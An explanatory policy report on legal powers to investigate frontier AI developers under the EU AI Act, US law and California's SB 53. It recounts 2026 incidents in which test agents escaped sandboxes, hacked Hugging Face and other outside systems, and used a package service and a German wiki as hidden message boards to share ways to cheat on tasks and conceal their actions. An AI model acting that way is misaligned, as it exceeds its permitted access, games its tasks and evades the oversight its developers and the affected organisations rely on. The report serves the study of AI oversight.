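# Lawful investigative access to frontier AI development programs

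## What is investigative access, and why is it being asked for now?

Investigative access is a legal power to obtain documents or testimony from an AI developer, or to inspect its computer systems or premises, whether or not the developer agrees. The power would apply to frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A national regulator, legislative committee, court or international body might hold it. Other industries already work under similar powers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing, where outsiders examine operations on site, often under statute.

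The question became urgent for AI in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. The companies learned of these break-ins late, and the public even later. Some related episodes were discovered only because people unconnected to the companies went looking.

### Access that depends on consent

Published reports, tests of finished models by invited outsiders, and audits that the developer commissions resemble investigative access, but all three depend on the developer's agreement.

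Published reports can be long and candid, but companies edit them. Anthropic said in a 2026 risk report that it redacted passages from the public version that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that outside evaluators should work permanently inside every frontier company. One of his reasons was that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", an admission that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

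Invited testers usually send prompts to a nearly final version of a model through a programming interface and study its responses. Most outside evaluation has taken this form, according to Charnock and colleagues. Developers choose whether to invite testers. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, promises outside evaluation "when available and feasible".

Commissioned audits can go much deeper. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work at Anthropic on these terms by 15 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators are allowed to publish their findings without the company's editorial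 control. This gives METR considerable independence, but Anthropic chose METR and granted the access. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, suggested that Anthropic's pledge of access might prove durable partly because it could discourage legislators from intervening. An audit can also be required by law and still be commissioned by the developer, as under Illinois' SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year.

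### Degrees of intrusion

A power to investigate can reach more or less far into a company. Running roughly from the lightest to the heaviest, an authority could:

1. Put written questions. A regulator asks how often in the past year a model reached the internet from a test environment that should have been closed.
2. Demand documents. The regulator orders the company to hand over its internal report on one such escape, together with the emails about it.
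3. Compel testimony. A security engineer must say under oath when the first alert came in and who heard about it.
4. Use a model. Government testers send their own prompts to an unreleased model on the company's computers, without ever holding a copy.
5. Examine weights and code. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Specialists study the weights directly and read the code of the environment from which the model escaped.
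6. Visit the site. On an agreed date, inspectors sit with the monitoring team and watch how it handles alerts.
7. Station resident inspectors. Bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees, a precedent that Amodei cites.
8. Arrive unannounced. Inspectors appear in the middle of a training run, before anyone has had time to prepare for them.

The order is only approximate. Letting a copy of the weights leave the building may put a company at more risk than hosting visitors for a month who take nothing away, and Charnock and colleagues list tighter physical security among the advantages of working on site. How deep the access goes is also separate from whether it is compulsory. Charnock and colleagues write that a developer might agree to unannounced visits by contract, which would make even the most intrusive item on the list voluntary.

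### What a developer holds

Customers use a finished model, while its developer also holds the weights, the training records and models it has no plan to sell. The developer also controls internal deployment, which is the use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its research and operations. Charnock and colleagues divide what an evaluator might want into infrastructure, staff who can explain it, and documents such as test results, activity logs and incident reports. The infrastructure includes monitoring systems, training environments and sandboxes (isolated computers for running a model's actions).

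Much of this material matters because problems can develop during training without being obvious in the product. When OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run, it found that its models had become more likely to pass data to one another through channels they weren't permitted to use. Nobody outside the company could have learned that without access to the records. The logs are also so large that a company may have evidence of an incident for months without having read it.

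Other lapses concern ordinary operations. Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, those filters were off on the platforms where contractors chatted with its models and rated them (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Roughly 50,000 people had this access. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. The public knows about the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it in a report.

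### The summer of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets, announced a break-in. An autonomous AI agent, a system that carries out long series of computer actions by itself, had entered part of the company's production infrastructure, taken credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company counted more than 17,000 recorded events and said it did not know which model was behind them. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

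Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they had escaped from the test environment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller chronology that starts ten weeks before the first disclosure. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through the same service, which OpenAI had not intended. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked out Artifactory. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident the next day, but the leaders of the response did not know that the agents had been using the service as a message board. The staff unintentionally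 erased the board when they rebuilt Artifactory, but testing resumed and the agents had made a new one by 8 July.

ExploitGym, the test involved, requires a model to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions elsewhere, and between 10 and 12 July they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to get deep into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI staff linked the alarm to the breach on 20 July.

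OpenAI's account changed as its review went on. Its first notice described the more capable of the models involved as "pre-release". On 28 July, OpenAI said this model was a research prototype for internal use only, which it had never intended to release. This matters to the dispute over access because a rule that requires tests before release does not cover a model that its maker never plans to release. OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a separate investigation on 26 August, within limits that OpenAI had set.

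Another episode became public without OpenAI's help when Reuters reported on 4 September that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). The agents had used the site to share ways to cheat on their tasks and hide what they did. According to a timeline by Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, they began posting there on 24 May, made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and stopped abruptly on 22 June. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four said that attempts to widen the internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged any investigation, and its spokesperson said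 the wiki did not belong in the Hugging Face report because it was unrelated.

OpenAI then acknowledged the wiki incident but did not say when it had learned of it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). No American law required it to disclose such an event. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI in writing whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but did not say when. By 9 September, independent researchers had traced agents to at least 12 more websites, including an FBI crime-statistics service and a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The link to OpenAI in these cases rests on traces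 the agents left behind, and OpenAI did not immediately comment.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, took credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed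 for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, then stopped when it concluded that the target was not part of the exercise.

Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. It named none of the organisations and withheld most of the transcripts to protect them. A wider search brought the count to four, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

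Each of these episodes would have called for a different power. If Reuters' sources are right, people at OpenAI knew about the wiki, and a written question that the company was legally required to answer might have been enough to reveal it. At Anthropic, by the company's account, nobody knew between April and late July. If a regulator had asked in June, the company could have honestly answered that nothing had happened, and only someone reading the logs could have discovered the episode.

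### The basic case for and against

Supporters of investigative access begin with the concern that developers control what the public learns about them. Amodei concedes this and wants governments to require every frontier company to host embedded evaluators. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered the OpenAI episodes. Voluntary evaluators also have little leverage. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said of the groups that examined OpenAI that "their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion", which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Supporters add that some dangers arise long before a product exists. Apollo Research, which hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*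 (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Contracts can give evaluators access to those procedures if the company is willing, but supporters conclude that only a legal power can do so if it is not.

Opponents answer that investigators would want to see what developers have most reason to guard. Training methods are trade secrets, and on-site evaluators will come across some of them by accident, a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge although they recommend such visits. Some of the information is itself dangerous, since a description of how a safeguard fails is also a guide to defeating it. Every additional person or agency with access to weights gives a thief or a foreign intelligence service another way to reach them. Investigations also take up the time of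 staff who would otherwise be fixing the problem, and fear of legal exposure may lead a company to write less down. Finally, opponents worry that officials could misuse the power. Governments buy AI systems, want them for their armies and police, and have friends and enemies among the companies that make them. An official who can open a developer's files on suspicion of danger could also do so to punish a critic, help a favoured competitor, or obtain the model.

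## What can the European Union already demand to see?

The European Union already has a legal right to investigative access, but has so far used only the mildest form of it. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act calls the companies providers and applies equally to American and European ones. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises them. Providers have had obligations under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the first disclosures about escaped agents.

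The Act places the heaviest obligations on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, they must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91, is to request information. It can demand the documentation the Act requires providers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. It has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. A request can produce only what the provider already knows, so it could not have uncovered Anthropic's incidents before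 the company found them.

An evaluation goes further, because the AI Office examines the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's official text, allows this on two grounds. The office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, but only if the answers to an information request were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it has not requested information first. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

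The second ground is meant mainly for cases where the Act's scientific panel has warned of a risk. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons. It doesn't oblige the office to act, and the office can investigate a systemic risk without one.

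Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it ask the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the substantive rules, withholds information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine for obstructing an investigation is the same as for the underlying breach.

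### How deep an evaluation can go

Article 92 covers access briefly, mentioning programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detail. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 July 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Under Article 2 of this regulation, the Commission must issue a decision specifying which components it wants to reach, by what technical means and by when. The decision can also set minimum speeds, which stops a provider from complying on paper with a connection too slow for serious testing. The access may cover:

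- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the system's internal state, which evaluators may inspect and modify while they interact with the model.

It may also include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the list is not exhaustive ("may include but is not limited to"). The provider must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. On paper, this is much deeper access than most invited testers get. For instance, an evaluator who can alter a model's internal state could test whether the model behaves differently when it no longer detects that it is being tested.

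The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The evaluation is also of the model, and the regulation does not list reading staff emails or questioning engineers. The Commission might be able to request emails under Article 91 if it can show that it needs them, but neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets it compel testimony.

The most contentious clause lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what they suspected and could train the next version to pass the same tests. But security teams also use logs to detect theft. If someone stole an evaluator's credentials while logging was off, the developer might have no record of what the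 thief did with its weights. The clause covers only the Commission's own access, and a carefully drafted decision could leave the developer's other security monitoring running. The regulation does not say who would keep a record in the developer's place, but it does not rule out an independent log. Sealing that log until the evaluation was over would meet much of the security objection.

The regulation also provides for information that a provider shares in real time or near real time. The Commission sets the method and duration, so a one-off inspection could become closer to monitoring for that period.

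### Outside experts and the provider's defence

Few officials could do this work. Before the enforcement powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It may take them directly from the scientific panel, recruit them through an open call and keep a standing list, or hire them under its ordinary procurement rules.

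When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with the provider or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. For example, it would have to consider METR's existing work at Anthropic before sending METR's staff into Anthropic or a competitor. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on them would exclude many of the people who know the work best. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn secret and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment. The provider can make a reasoned objection to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

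The provider gains substantial rights only when the Commission moves towards a fine. The Commission must then send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. From that point the provider also has access to the file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets redacted. A small number of named outside lawyers and experts receive the rest, normally unredacted, and may not share it with the provider. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

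Secrets that a developer hands over in such proceedings have limited protection. The Commission can require the developer to justify its claim of confidentiality document by document, and may treat the material as non-confidential if the developer fails to do this. If the Commission finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it can show even a genuine business secret to the other side after giving the owner at least a week to object.

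This timing will trouble a developer more than the length limits. A company ordered to give access to its weights cannot yet see the evidence that prompted the order, because access to the file begins only with the preliminary findings. It could challenge the order in the EU's courts, but it would have to argue its case without seeing that evidence.

The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It may do this if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The limitation period for fines is five years, but each request for information or access restarts it, up to a total of ten years. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for conduct in the summer of 2026 as late as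 2036, or later if litigation suspends the limitation period.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published in December). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also placed the first use of the powers in that week in an interview with Euractiv published on 26 August (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Chinese technology site Huxiu gave the date as 29 August (*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026), but the requests were already public by then.

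There were two batches, which later reports sometimes treat as one. The first went to more than 30 AI companies and concerned copyright, particularly the training data summary required by the Act, which many providers had published only in outline or not at all. The second concerned safety and security and went to some developers of "the most advanced" models. Virkkunen did not name these developers, but told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. Huxiu listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but the Commission has not published a full list.

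The safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen added in October that the Commission was asking whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

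The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company that receives a simple request can be fined for a false answer but not for failing to answer, and the AI Office seems to follow a similar sequence. According to Euractiv, companies have a legal duty to reply, but a company that ignores the first request gets a second, and only then risks a fine for not answering. Mätzler found the letters more complicated than their title suggested, and reported that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

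By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised by Constantin. A Commission spokesperson later said the Commission had asked how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

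As far as the Commission has disclosed, it has not followed up with an Article 92 evaluation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Such proceedings can lead to a fine, and the Commission can open them without having examined a model.

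Some campaigners think this would be a mistake. In an open letter to EU leaders, the Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called for the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and market removal. As Uuk recounts, they also argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should develop the ability to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The first months of enforcement support part of their complaint. The Commission has asked for better answers, but there is no public sign that it has checked any against a company's own systems.

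### Does the Act reach a model that nobody has released?

The companies' best legal defence is in the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point. Zhang Ying argued in Huxiu that, together, these provisions mean the Act's safety obligations start only when a model is released to the market, and so don't cover the stage at which the summer's incidents happened. On this reading, the OpenAI research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack was not legally a general-purpose model, so the AI Office could not evaluate it under Article 92.

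According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, however, officials hold that the research exclusion stops protecting an activity once an escaped agent has effects outside the laboratory, for instance on Hugging Face's users in the EU. Bloomberg's sources also argued that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

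The Act's text gives little support to the argument from effects, though the argument is appealing as policy. The exclusion depends on what a company was doing with a model and whether the model was on the market, and an escape changes neither. Under Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox by accident does not fit this definition well.

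The argument from risk assessment is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic are already providers because they sell other models in Europe, and Article 55 obliges them to assess systemic risks that stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble supports this argument. It limits the research exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override the articles, so a court might give this one little weight against a clear definition.

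Whether the Act covers OpenAI's prototype may then depend largely on how it was trained. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treated a model's life as beginning with its large initial training run, and it treated later versions built on that run as the same model. If the prototype shared its initial training with a product already on sale, the Commission could argue that it was a stage in the life of a model that the Act covers. If OpenAI trained the prototype from scratch, that argument fails. Anthropic may have a weaker claim to the exclusion, since its incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 as well as an internal research model. The exclusion does not apply to any model that was already on the market when it escaped.

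No court has ruled on the question, and information requests are unlikely to lead to a ruling, since both companies have answered theirs. A demand for the weights of an unreleased model would be much more likely to end up in court. Even if the Commission won, the Act's most drastic measure, taking a model off the European market, would not affect a model that its developer uses only in-house. The Commission would then have to rely on fines and on requests to reduce the risk.

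### No right to enter the building

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives the Commission a right to enter a provider's premises, although it can search offices in competition cases and inspect the premises of the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. When a company builds an AI product on its own model, Article 75 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product. Under general EU product law, those powers include on-site inspections. But they exist to check finished products such as chatbots, and using them to investigate a training run would invite an immediate legal challenge.

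Evaluators might still work on site by agreement. A developer ordered to give access to its weights could well prefer to seat the Commission's experts at a secured computer in its own offices rather than send a copy to Brussels. But it would know when they were coming and could decide which rooms they saw. Even a formal right of entry would be of limited use against companies whose main offices and research staff are in California, where EU officials have no authority to enforce an inspection and would need the company's consent or help from American authorities.

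## What can American authorities compel, and what do courts forbid?

No US federal statute gives an agency the power to inspect a company specifically because it develops frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the United States, but American law has no counterpart to Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. Officials have to use general powers that legislators wrote to address consumer fraud, military supplies or ordinary crime.

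With a search warrant, FBI agents could enter a developer's offices over its objection and seize its servers. To get one, they would have to persuade a judge that they would probably find evidence of a crime, which may be hard when nobody meant any harm. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). But the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, so a company whose AI agents escaped by accident may not have broken it, however much damage they did.

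The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president steer industry for national defence, comes closest to providing a general inspection power. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and its text covers sworn testimony and the inspection of premises. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act requiring developers to report on their training runs, who held their model weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order in 2025.

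Lawyers disagree about whether a president could use the Act this way again. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the information power exists mainly to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war, and that none of the Act's provisions fits forcing a company to hand over a model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI written while Biden's order was in force, calls the main public objections to the order "legally dubious". It concedes that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and that an open-ended reporting duty was unusual. The section's wording favours the memorandum's view, but any inspection must help to administer the Act. Asking whether the armed forces could depend on a developer in a crisis would fit that purpose much better than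 asking why its agents had taken over a German wiki.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is the federal agency that has used compulsion. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, a subpoena-like order that it can issue before any lawsuit to obtain documents, written answers or testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC cannot fine it and must ask a federal court to order compliance.

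The FTC opened its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The press reported it on 30 September, and on 14 October the agency sent each company a demand more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). No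 lawsuit or settlement had become public by early December.

The request for marketing materials follows from the FTC's authority to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, so investigators will want to compare what a company told customers about safety with its own incident reports. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

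Neither test fits the summer's events well. Hugging Face was harmed by OpenAI's models, but not as a customer using them, and OpenAI had never offered the research prototype to anyone. The FTC might argue that people whose data was on the breached servers were injured consumers, or that a company deceives buyers if it advertises its care with dangerous models but handles them carelessly in the laboratory. Those arguments would matter a great deal in a lawsuit but much less to the demand for documents, because courts let agencies investigate before they have shown that the law applies.

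A civil investigative demand does not let FTC staff enter a building or sit with a monitoring team. It may cover model weights, since the statute includes electronically stored information, but a developer would surely contest such a demand as excessive. The FTC also has little reason to investigate a danger that has not yet affected consumers.

### Subpoenas from Congress

Congressional committees have a wider scope and can subpoena documents and witnesses on any matter on which Congress might legislate, including frontier AI. Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, the two members who wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, had no subpoena power as individuals, so the company could decline to answer them. Ignoring a committee would have been much riskier.

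Defying a congressional committee's subpoena can be a crime, but the Justice Department, which is part of the administration, decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against private companies. Either route can take months.

Developers have particular reason to fear giving trade secrets to congressional committees. The Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued or prosecuted for what they disclose in a hearing, whereas a federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets commits a crime. A committee can agree to keep material secret, but a developer cannot reliably enforce the agreement. Committees lack the staff and equipment to test a model, so they are better suited to finding out who knew what and when.

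### Testing by agreement

The government's technical expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose access depends on contracts. The center signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that the new agreements allow testing before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model can do when it is not refusing requests, but developers decide whether to supply them.

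The June executive order added a second voluntary scheme to these agreements. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before a wider release. Levi and colleagues point out that the order expressly says it creates no mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. It carries no penalty for staying out, though they expect that companies which do so may be less competitive for government contracts. The White House finished the details on 3 August but did not publish the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

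Ball and Frazier see advantages in this approach. Developers have a strong incentive to take a federal test, because one that skipped it could be blamed for a later wave of cyberattacks. Officials can also start at once instead of waiting for Congress or the courts. The approach works best when a company is about to launch a product and wants reassurance. It works less well for a model kept for internal use, and worst when officials suspect the company of hiding something.

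The testers' independence is also in some doubt. The administration has renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. As of November, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### The White House Accord

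On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to other computer systems
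- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord covers training, so it is broader than a promise to test finished products. It would apply to an episode like OpenAI's if the company followed it faithfully.

The signatories set deadlines on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord gives no official the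 right to read the auditors' findings.

The accord provides no consequence for a company that does nothing, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. For example, an auditor hired to check whether alerts reach the right people could do so thoroughly without opening the logs of a training run.

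The pledge may still have some indirect legal force. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, chiefly about privacy, as deception. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the agency could use its ordinary powers against the developer. A missed deadline alone would make a weaker case, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, the official best placed to make this argument, already follows the accord closely because he also helps lead the task force.

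In October the task force announced what Curi called an industry-wide mandate to notify it of incidents immediately and to fix them. But a White House task force has no regulatory power of its own, and a company would not break a federal statute merely by failing to report an incident to it.

### What state officials can see

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to check their claims. However, the statute is clearer about trusting companies to design those practices than about how government bodies can check the claims.

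SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives regular confidential summaries, normally quarterly, of these companies' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. It also receives confidential reports of any "critical safety incident", due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Act does not give the office the right to demand the tests and logs behind these documents.

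The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Act defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the Hugging Face break-in met neither condition.

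California's attorney general enforces SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An older law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas while investigating a suspected breach, and this power provides the deepest access under SB 53. A developer's published framework therefore informs the public and also gives the attorney general a set of promises to investigate. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, and their reports may lead the attorney general to suspect a breach.

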